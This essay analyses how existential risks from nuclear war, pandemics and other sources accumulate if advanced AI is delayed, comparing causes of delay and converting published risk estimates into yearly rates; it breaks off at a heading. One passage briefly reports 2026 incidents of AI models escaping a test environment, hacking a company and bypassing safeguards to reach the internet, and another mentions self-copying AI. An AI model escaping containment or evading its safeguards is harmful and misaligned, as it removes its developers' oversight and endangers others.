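# Planning for nuclear, biological and other existential risks if advanced AI is paused, banned or stalled

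## What remains dangerous if advanced AI is delayed

Suppose that in 2027 the United States, China and every other country able to train the largest AI models sign a treaty that halts work on more capable ones, and that the treaty holds for forty years. By 2067 nobody has built an AI smarter than its makers, so the signatories' fear that one would escape human control has not come true. Meanwhile the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals through crises and changes of government, and biologists have become steadily better at building viruses. The treaty suspended the danger from advanced AI but left these others in place for decades in which such an AI, had it turned out well, might have helped to reduce them.

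People disagree about whether advanced AI would have reduced nuclear, biological and other existential risks. But forty years of living with nuclear weapons carry more risk than ten, and planning for a long delay starts from that longer exposure.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as a delay

The usual definition of existential risks comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes them in *The Precipice* (2020) as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is therefore either human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of most of humanity's future potential. Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as such a loss. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he described two ways people could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. They could be reduced forever to foraging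 in a ruined environment, or enslaved by a global totalitarian regime they could never escape.

This definition is very strict. Ord excludes new dark ages, however terrible, as long as they end. A nuclear war that killed two billion people and left the rest able to rebuild over several centuries would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Anyone planning for 2067 has reason to care about both. But the probability of a global catastrophe is little help in estimating the probability of an existential one without a reasoned estimate of how likely recovery is.

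Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later, uses close variants of both definitions and treats the two concepts as similar. But AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. It could take over most office work and remake the economy, for example, without being able to plan better than the best generals and virologists. A treaty could in principle allow such AI while forbidding superintelligence.

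"Delay" here means years without transformative AI, whether because of a moratorium or a stall. A moratorium is a legally imposed halt to some AI development. It is a pause if it is meant to be temporary and a ban if it has no end date. A stall is a delay that nobody chose, which happens because research plateaus, computing power runs short or a catastrophe wrecks the industry.

A treaty against "more capable" AI also needs something inspectors can measure. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. (Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total used in training.) During training, a developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and keeps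 adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would complete in about eighteen days. Treaty drafters like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because very large totals take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, both hard to hide. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a better model, so a developer who stayed at a limit set in 2027 might build something far more capable in 2060 than in 2027.

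### Risks that grow with time and risks that come once

Much of this debate rests on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risks, which come from being in a certain situation and grow with the time spent there, and step risks, which come from making a change. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where going twice as fast does not halve the danger.

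Nuclear war is the human-made state risk that people have lived with longest, and Ord recounts an episode that illustrates how such a risk works. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a US warship dropped warning charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo made ready, and the political officer, whose agreement he needed, gave it. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough. B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The danger came from weapons and a standoff that already existed, rather than from a new invention, and it would still have been there the next month. Because no nuclear war followed, a count of past wars would miss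 this close call.

Building superintelligence looks like a step risk. It might go badly wrong when it happens, and the probability depends mostly on how well people have prepared. Ord calls this kind of risk transition risk, which for AI means the one-off risk of existential catastrophe when advanced AI is introduced. Background risk is existential risk from all sources other than future advanced AI, and it accumulates for as long as the delay lasts. It includes risk from AI already in use when the treaty takes effect, because the moratorium would not prevent someone from using a 2026 model to plan an attack in 2040.

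The division into state risks and step risks is a simplification. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concedes that AI may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, though he expects the same reasoning to apply. A more serious complication is that other technologies would keep advancing while AI was halted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that a delay exposes humanity to step risks from other inventions, including synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, as well as to more years of the familiar state risks. An invention can also change the state risk that follows it. If a future technique let any competent laboratory make a pathogen able to end civilisation, its discovery would be a step risk, and every later year in which the technique remained available would add to the total risk.

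This makes one inference in the EA Forum entry doubtful as a guide to delay. The entry argues that step risks tend to be man-made and that man-made risks are much the larger share of existential risk, so most of the danger lies in moving to new states and little in staying put. But nuclear arsenals are man-made, and they are dangerous even if nothing changes. More importantly, a world that has stopped AI is not staying put, because its biology, weapons and politics all keep changing.

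A pause postpones the risk of the transition to advanced AI until the pause ends. The benefit depends on whether people use that time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. A ban that held forever would eliminate the transition risk, but the background risk from nuclear, biological and other threats would keep accumulating indefinitely.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The tool for measuring this is the hazard rate: the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is h and stays constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T, and the cumulative risk is

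1 − (1 − h)^T.

Take a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for its roundness. The chance of surviving the forty years of the treaty is 0.999 multiplied by itself forty times, or 0.961. The cumulative risk is 3.9 percent, so about 4. Other made-up rates give other totals:

| Hazard rate per year | Over 10 years | Over 40 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.0 percent |
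| 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 3.9 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 33 percent | 63 percent |

Multiplying the annual rate by the number of years is close enough when the rate is low, but it overstates the total risk when the rate is high, because a civilisation that perishes in year ten is no longer at risk in year thirty. At 1 percent a year for forty years, multiplication gives 40 percent, but the correct total is 33 percent. The total grows with time even if the annual risk stays constant. At a constant 0.1 percent, people who reach 2066 face the same risk that year as people did in 2028.

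Hazard rates change over time, and the cumulative risk depends on their sum over the years. Twenty years at 0.05 percent followed by twenty at 0.15 percent gives the same 3.9 percent as forty years at 0.1 percent. While the rates are small, the yearly hazards from war and pandemics can also be added together to give approximately the combined hazard. Researchers often estimate risk per century, and those estimates need converting before anyone applies them to a delay of another length. Ten percent per century, spread evenly, is a little over 0.1 percent a year and about 4 percent over forty years.

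The treaty adds only the difference between that 4 percent and the risk people would have faced without it. Suppose that without a treaty, superintelligence would have arrived safely in 2037 and ended all other existential risks at once. The treaty would then have added thirty years of exposure, or about 3 percentage points of risk. If superintelligence would have done nothing about the other risks, the treaty would have added no background risk, because people would have faced the same forty years of it either way. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a pause is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

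The yearly figure, h, is the weak point in any such calculation. In the interview with Fitch, Ord observes that scientists like to establish a small probability by running hundreds of trials, and that nobody can do this for an event that has never happened and would leave no one to record it. Estimates of h therefore rest on judgement from the best evidence available. If h is ten times too high, the forty-year total is too high by nearly as much.

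### Who raises the question

Critics of a pause object that other dangers would remain while AI is delayed. Bostrom makes this argument most fully in a 2026 paper, where he begins by denying that the choice is between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Others have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. Without surgery the patient will probably be fine on any given day, but the daily risks add up, so refusing the operation is also a gamble. The comparison allows for some delay, since a patient may reasonably wait if a better surgeon is on the way.

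In that argument, two separate harms accumulate during a delay. One is existential risk, which Bostrom expects to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear. The other is ordinary death, which he puts at 170,000 people a day, or about 2.5 billion over forty years at a constant rate. He hopes that superintelligence would cure disease and reverse ageing. For someone who cares about the people now alive, those deaths weigh very heavily against waiting, but they are not background risk, because humanity survives them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of existing people. In a note posted with it, Bostrom explains that he left an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for future work that might never get done.

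So Bostrom's 2026 paper does not show that a delay raises the chance of existential catastrophe, and his earlier view leaned the other way. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on his 2014 book, he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. One reader, Kenzi Amodei, replied by citing the Great Filter, the hypothesis that some obstacle stops almost all life from spreading through the universe. If that obstacle lies ahead and is something other than AI, waiting is more dangerous than it looks. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports that the 2026 paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and he calls its support for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

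The same facts create a planning problem for people who want a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. A background risk of 4 percent will not change the mind of someone who believes that, but the risk remains during the long wait they are committed to. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they apparently favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The longer such a treaty lasts, the more time there is for a war or a pandemic to ruin what it was meant to protect.

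People who work on nuclear and biological risk have a more personal stake, because the answer affects whether their work still matters. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing that humanity faces and estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of them. A young virologist who reads it may well wonder about switching fields, and much depends on when superintelligence arrives. A vaccine research programme that starts in 2027 and needs fifteen years to mature will have achieved very little if superintelligence arrives in 2032 and either kills everyone or makes pandemics trivial to stop. Under the forty-year treaty, the programme would be ready in 2042 and could be used for twenty-five years before the treaty expires.

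## Telling the causes of delay apart

The fifteen-year vaccine programme is worthwhile under the forty-year treaty partly because universities stay open, researchers can use existing AI models, and American and Chinese officials get on well enough to inspect each other's data centres. Suppose instead that a war delays superintelligence by forty years. In 2029 China blockades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and the supply of advanced chips collapses. The programme might lose its funding to the war effort, and its staff would be trying to finish while two nuclear powers fought each other. A plan written for the treaty could easily fail in the war, even though advanced AI is equally late in both cases.

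Four things could delay transformative AI for a long time: a moratorium that governments keep, a plateau in what AI can do, a shortage of computing power, or a nuclear war or pandemic that comes first.

### A moratorium that holds

Governments that wanted to stop AI would need to control AI chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they might do this, following a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett works at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. States would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and move every large cluster of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that lets people train better models with less compute, and allow their rivals to check all of this.

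People could go on using most existing AI during a moratorium. A leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on only a few, so governments would find its use much harder to police than its training. Barnett would let existing models run, assuming that none is yet "catastrophically dangerous". By this he means a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another that could, or be modified to do either. If someone trains such a model before the treaty, deleting it would not be enough to reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. A moratorium's start date therefore determines how capable an AI both vaccine researchers and would-be attackers have while it lasts.

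Past moratoriums give little idea of how long one on AI would last. Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on testing broke down in 1961, but the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere is still in force. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months, and eventually closed all its nuclear power plants. A pause on AI could easily become permanent too. If governments demand proof of safety before they lift it, they may wait a very long time, since no one can yet prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. They may also fear a sudden jump in capability when developers can again use all their chips for training.

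Of the four causes, a moratorium probably gives the most warning, because treaty talks between great powers are hard to conceal and verification takes preparation. Scher and Thiergart judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used. But inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments let them into the data centres. A frightening accident might therefore lead governments to impose a crude halt within months and add better monitoring years later.

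Nuclear arsenals and dangerous biology would remain under such a treaty, but the governments responsible for them would be talking to each other. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Countries that can inspect each other's data centres have contacts they could use in a nuclear crisis or an outbreak, but an accusation of cheating could damage those contacts.

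### A plateau in capability

A plateau would begin when developers spend far more on training but their models improve little. Investors would then lose interest and cut funding, which would slow research further. The start of a plateau would be hard to recognise, because one disappointing generation of models might be only a temporary setback.

No law would restrict existing AI during a plateau. Companies, armies and biology laboratories would keep finding uses for it, and developers could still make models cheaper or specialise them. Chips would also spread to more owners in more countries, whereas a moratorium like the one MIRI proposes would gather them where inspectors could monitor them. Twenty years of plateau might therefore leave more people able to misuse AI than twenty years of moratorium, even though the best model would have become no more capable in either case.

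Nobody can say how long this would last, because a single idea could end it. One candidate in *The Closing Window* is a new approach to AI that needs far less compute. Another is inference scaling, which means letting a trained model work longer on a problem, as today's reasoning models do. This could keep raising performance after larger training runs stop helping.

Meanwhile, hardware would keep improving. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If that continued through a twenty-year plateau, computation would become a hundred to a thousand times cheaper. Whoever found the missing idea in 2047 could test it on machines that a small company can afford, and governments might not learn of it until the new model was running.

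A plateau in AI progress neither requires cooperation between governments nor damages it, but it would remove the main reason for an AI treaty. After fifteen years of little progress, few politicians would work on monitoring data centres, so the world could be less ready for superintelligence in 2047 than it was in 2027. The plateau would at least free some officials and researchers to work on nuclear and biological risk.

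### A shortage of computing power

AI developers depend on very few suppliers. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of companies supply two critical inputs, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. He counts this as an advantage for governments, which would have few sites to watch. This concentration is also a weakness, because most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A blockade could cut off their exports, and an invasion could destroy them or leave them without engineers and spare parts.

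A shortage of electricity would probably slow AI for some years without stopping it. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so developers can see the shortage coming, and they can move to places with spare capacity. A shortage of memory chips would probably have the same effect, unless a war cut off their suppliers too.

AI would keep advancing for a while even if the chip factories were lost, because existing chips would work for years and researchers would learn to do more with them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the lowest rate, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could, after a little over two years, train a model that would have needed ten times as many chips at the start. After five years the factor would be 243. The gains would probably be smaller in a real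 shortage, because researchers find these improvements by running experiments, which also need chips. Still, a two-year blockade would hardly delay transformative AI by decades. For a delay that long, the shortage would have to outlast the existing chips, or the war would have to destroy many of them.

A war over Taiwan might come with a few weeks' notice, as ships and troops gathered, or with less. Existing models would stay in use, and armed forces would probably get priority on the chips that run them. Barnett expects a direct conflict between the United States and China to make even basic diplomacy on AI unworkable. He also expects it to increase the pressure to build more advanced AI, since either side may hope for a decisive military advantage. AI progress would then be slower, but two nuclear powers would be at war, with a stronger motive to race as soon as chips were available again.

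### A catastrophe that comes first

A nuclear war or a pandemic could delay AI by killing the people who build it and destroying what they need, but it would have to be very severe. Covid-19 contributed to a chip shortage that lasted about two years, yet OpenAI released GPT-3 in the first months of the pandemic. A much worse disaster could set AI back for far longer, because chip-making is among the most complex industrial processes and relies on suppliers on several continents. A world that had lost its ports and power grids would restore many simpler industries first, so advanced chip-making might take decades to recover, or centuries if civilisation collapsed.

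Survivors would still have some AI. The parameters (weights) of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so thousands of people could hold copies. Anyone with electricity and a few working chips could run a model to get medical advice or help with a weapon, long before anyone could train a new one.

A missile attack might come with minutes of warning, and a pandemic with weeks. Afterwards, survivors would have weaker hospitals and less food while still facing the remaining arsenals and any further outbreaks, so another disaster could do more damage than the same disaster today. Nuclear war would leave little trust between the countries that fought it. Governments might still cooperate after a natural pandemic, but less readily if they suspected one of them had made the virus.

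| Cause | Possible length | Warning | AI still in use | Other existential risks | Cooperation between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | A few years to many decades | Months to years of negotiation | Most models that exist at the start | Continue, with better channels for managing them | Must keep working |
| Plateau | Unknown | Unclear at the start, perhaps none at the end | All of it, in more and more hands | Misuse of existing AI spreads | Little affected, but less interest in an AI treaty |
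| Loss of chips through war | A few years, or decades if the damage is great | Weeks or less | Existing models, with armies first in line | Nuclear risk rises sharply | Has failed |
| Shortage of electricity or memory | Several years of slower progress | Often years | All of it | Little change | Little affected |
| Earlier catastrophe | Decades or centuries, if very severe | Minutes to weeks | Surviving copies, where there is power | A weakened world is more exposed to all of them | Badly damaged after a war, uncertain after a pandemic |

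### What the cause changes in a plan

Applying one hazard rate to every kind of delay can produce large errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that background risk is 0.05 percent a year under a working treaty and 0.5 percent a year in the hostile decades after a war over chips. Over forty years, the total risk is 2 percent under the treaty and 18 percent after the war. A planner who thinks the two equally likely could average them to 10 percent, which is five times the risk under the treaty and little more than half the risk after the war.

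The cause of a delay also determines which projects can work. An agreement for Chinese and American laboratories to share virus samples within days could be very valuable under a moratorium, because the moratorium would show that the two governments can cooperate, but it would be nearly worthless in a war over Taiwan. A stock of good face masks would be useful in both cases, and also if AI progress plateaued. After a catastrophe, survivors would need food, clean water and electricity before any plan for AI, and they could rely only on what people had stored or written down beforehand.

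A plateau in AI progress could end whenever someone finds the missing idea, so a programme that produces nothing until its thirtieth year may be overtaken by advanced AI before it has any results. Funders could reduce that risk by choosing programmes that produce useful results along the way, and by continuing to fund research on making advanced AI safe even when advanced AI seems far off.

People who campaign for a pause naturally plan for the delay they want, in which governments cooperate most. They may get a different kind of delay, or one kind followed by another. If war broke out in the fifteenth year of a treaty, AI might stay delayed while inspections and hotlines stopped. Part of any plan should therefore still work when governments are not speaking to each other.

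### Whether governments will stop AI

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses (not the Barnett at MIRI), estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. These could start as an outright ban, a temporary pause that governments kept extending, or regulation so strict that it amounted to a ban. He doubted that the world could maintain them for more than a few decades without something like a global police state, because a country that abandoned them could grow enormously rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from undercutting the rest. His range was a personal judgement made before the events of 2026.

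That year, companies began to pause training for short periods. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI then halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI delayed training again in September, after a model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports both that delay and one at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January at the earliest, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the change.

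These pauses lasted weeks, and none of them bound a competitor. Outsiders also cannot easily check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. The blog's author still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

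The companies' leaders are not asking for a halt either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress that would "still seem fast". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wrote in a second essay in November that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training of models whose capabilities have outrun their safety. Lotz reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

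A regulator with the power to block training could still cause a long delay that no legislature had voted for. If it may refuse permission until safety catches up, and nobody can show that safety has, it could keep refusing. That would be the strict regulation in Matthew Barnett's estimate, but it would stop AI only in the countries that adopted it. Amodei's essay leaves the thresholds for a qualified agency to set.

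Governments were further from a moratorium than the companies' statements might suggest. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him saying the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. Washington may become more willing to regulate, since Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections and, as Lotz notes, calls for restrictions are growing there.

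The United States and China have at least begun to talk. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue, in which they expect to compare ways of testing models before release, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In Shenzhen, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports from an interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. These measures could help in a crisis, and a treaty would need something like them, but none of them limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

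Political will might also come too late. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five, steady improvement in algorithms and a new approach to building AI, make training cheaper. The other three are creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing AI that can copy itself and survive without human help. Six more developments would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to owners nobody tracks and a world with more than two leading powers. Only four look reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and a refusal to accept inspections.

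Barnett concludes that governments should now start tracking chips and keep the supply chain narrow, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. His institute wants a halt, and the ratings are his own judgement. But the case for keeping a halt possible also applies to governments that do not want one, and the steps he proposes cost far less than a moratorium.

On this evidence, a worldwide treaty in 2027 looks very unlikely. Restrictions that begin later and last more than ten years are harder to rule out. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents that did limited damage, and an accident that killed many people could change what voters and leaders will accept. Whether governments could still enforce a halt would depend largely on what had happened to chips and algorithms by then.

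### Whether AI will stall

There was little sign of a plateau in late 2026. Barnett sees no clear sign of slowing, and Amodei gives the speed of progress since about the summer as the first of his two reasons for holding back. Both want AI development restrained, which may affect how they interpret the trend, but Amodei's company makes its money from better models and has little to gain by calling its own progress too fast. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts, treats a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, along with steady progress and sharp acceleration. Rapid progress so far doesn't rule out a plateau, because progress would look rapid until shortly before one began.

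A chip shortage depends mostly on whether China and the United States stay at peace. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and were visibly warm in Shenzhen, although The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction over American limits on chip sales. The United States is also trying to make its supplies safer, and four days before the Shenzhen meeting it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. Taiwan is not among the signatories that Asianet Newsable lists.

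People can expect transformative AI to be decades away for different reasons. Someone might expect it only in 2050 because current methods will run into limits, because chips and power will be scarce, or because regulators will step in. Each cause of delay could require quite different plans for the decades before AI arrives, even if the expected year is the same.

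## Estimating the risk that does not come from future AI

The hazard rates in the examples so far, such as 0.1 percent a year, were made up for easy arithmetic. Researchers have published real estimates, but most include the danger from advanced AI, and not all count the same outcome. These estimates have to be converted into a yearly rate for a world in which advanced AI is delayed.

### Ord's estimates

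In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. AI is the largest part, at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, unforeseen human-made dangers 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. His figures for older threats are much smaller: 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural disasters combined.

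These estimates are one philosopher's judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", so the difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 means little.

The figure for natural disasters is the best supported, because humanity has lived with them for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If they had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. Only survivors can make this calculation, which weakens it a little. Most of the natural risk comes from supervolcanoes, which 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives 100 times the probability of asteroids and comets combined. Ord's estimate for asteroids is 1 in a million and that of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*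 (2023) is 1 in 300 million, but both are too small to affect a plan for the next forty years.

Climate change will certainly do harm during a long delay, and a hotter world may be more prone to war. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is low because he counts only harm from which civilisation could never recover. Spread over a century, that risk adds about 0.001 percent a year.

The unforeseen dangers and the mixed group matter much more to the total because together they make up over half of Ord's non-AI risk. He has reason to include them, since a list of threats drawn up in 1930 would have omitted both nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. But nobody can check a probability for a danger nobody has thought of, and leaving out both entries cuts the estimated hazard rate by more than half.

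### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect such estimates took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, found mainly through university departments and organisations working on existential risk. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade each other. Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked for decades, the institute rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers, and gave prizes for good arguments.

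The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute did not want 169 people discussing how to make a pathogen that could cause either, so it asked about such pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that only seven specialists in biological risk answered the later survey.

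In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gives a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gives 1 percent and 9 percent. The table compares the median estimates for each cause, most of which Rose Hadshar collected, with Ord's figures.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe, 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 |
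|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 percent | 3 percent | 0.38 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 percent | 0.55 percent | 0.074 percent | 4 percent |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.0018 percent | 1 percent |
| Other natural disasters | 0.01 percent | – | 0.0043 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Total from all causes | 16.7 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |

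### From a century to a year

Rearranging the formula for cumulative risk gives the constant hazard rate behind a risk of P over T years:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Without AI, P for Ord is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each of his other dangers. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that each of his estimates assumes nothing else has ended humanity's prospects first, which is why the chances can be multiplied. The product is 0.913, so P is 8.7 percent and the hazard rate is 0.091 percent a year. Subtracting Ord's 10 percent for AI from his 16.7 percent total would give 6.7 percent, partly because his rounded entries add up to more than his rounded total.

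The tournament's forecasts run for 78 years, to the end of 2100, and AI can be removed from them in two ways. Combining the superforecasters' figures for the non-AI causes in the table gives a risk of 0.09 percent. The other method starts from their 1 percent total. Dividing the 99 percent chance of surviving everything by the 99.62 percent chance of surviving AI gives a 99.38 percent chance of surviving the other causes. That is a risk of 0.62 percent, nearly seven times the first estimate.

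Part of this gap may be risk from causes the institute did not ask about separately, including climate change and unforeseen technologies. Using medians also contributes to the gap. The person with the median answer on nuclear war rarely has the median answer on pathogens, and when a few people give very high answers, the medians for separate causes usually add up to less than the median for the total. Neither method is clearly better, so the next table shows both.

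| Level | Basis | Non-AI risk | Per year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Superforecasters, listed causes | 0.09 percent | 0.001 percent | 0.05 percent |
| | Superforecasters, total without AI | 0.62 percent | 0.008 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Middle | Experts, listed causes | 1.6 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.8 percent |
| | Experts, total without AI | 3.1 percent | 0.04 percent | 1.6 percent |
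| High | Ord, all causes except AI | 8.7 percent | 0.09 percent | 3.6 percent |

The made-up rate of 0.1 percent is therefore close to Ord's figure and about a hundred times the lowest estimate. Over the forty-year treaty, background risk could be 1 in 28 or 1 in 2,000, depending on which estimate one accepts.

All these rates are based on the assumption that the danger stays constant. Shulman and Thornley also assume this when they convert a century's risk into a decade's, but they give reasons to doubt the assumption. The worst years for engineered pandemics may be more than a decade away, and most nuclear risk may come from future technology that makes a country fear losing its ability to strike back, but people may be better prepared by then. If the risk starts low and rises, the first ten years of a delay would be safer than the table implies, and the last ten more dangerous.

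### Why removing AI is not a simple subtraction

Background risk includes harm done with existing AI, so it should include some of the risk listed under AI. When the tournament's teams explained how AI might kill huge numbers of people, they mentioned nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and attacks on supply chains. One team expected armed forces to adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it well, which could lead to nuclear war. If existing models accounted for a tenth of the AI risk, Ord's background rate would rise by about a tenth, and the lowest rate in the table would rise by about two fifths.

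The opposite error is also possible, because estimates for pathogens may include attacks that only a future AI could carry out. Williams found it odd that the biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, when their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. One explanation she offers is that they were thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen by itself, which the narrower questions did not cover. If half of their 1 percent depended on future AI, the middle rate would fall by about a third.

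Forecasters also had to consider whether advanced AI would arrive. Ord gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2120. Suppose it arrives halfway through the century in half of all futures and then ends every other danger. Ord's 8.7 percent would then reflect an average of 75 years of nuclear and biological risk instead of 100, so the yearly rate without AI would be 0.12 percent, a third higher than in the table. If advanced AI would instead make wars and pandemics more likely, the yearly rate without it would be lower than in the table.

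The superforecasters' numbers probably need less correction of this kind. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of human extinction if AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters said 1 percent by 2100. They had earlier put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225 percent without that condition. Taken at face value, the two answers imply a less than one in four chance that such AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters were therefore mostly picturing a century in which AI comes late, which is the scenario someone planning for a delay needs to assess. It would be better to ask forecasters directly how likely nuclear war or a pandemic is to end humanity by 2100 if nobody has built transformative AI.

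### How the outcome counted changes the ranking

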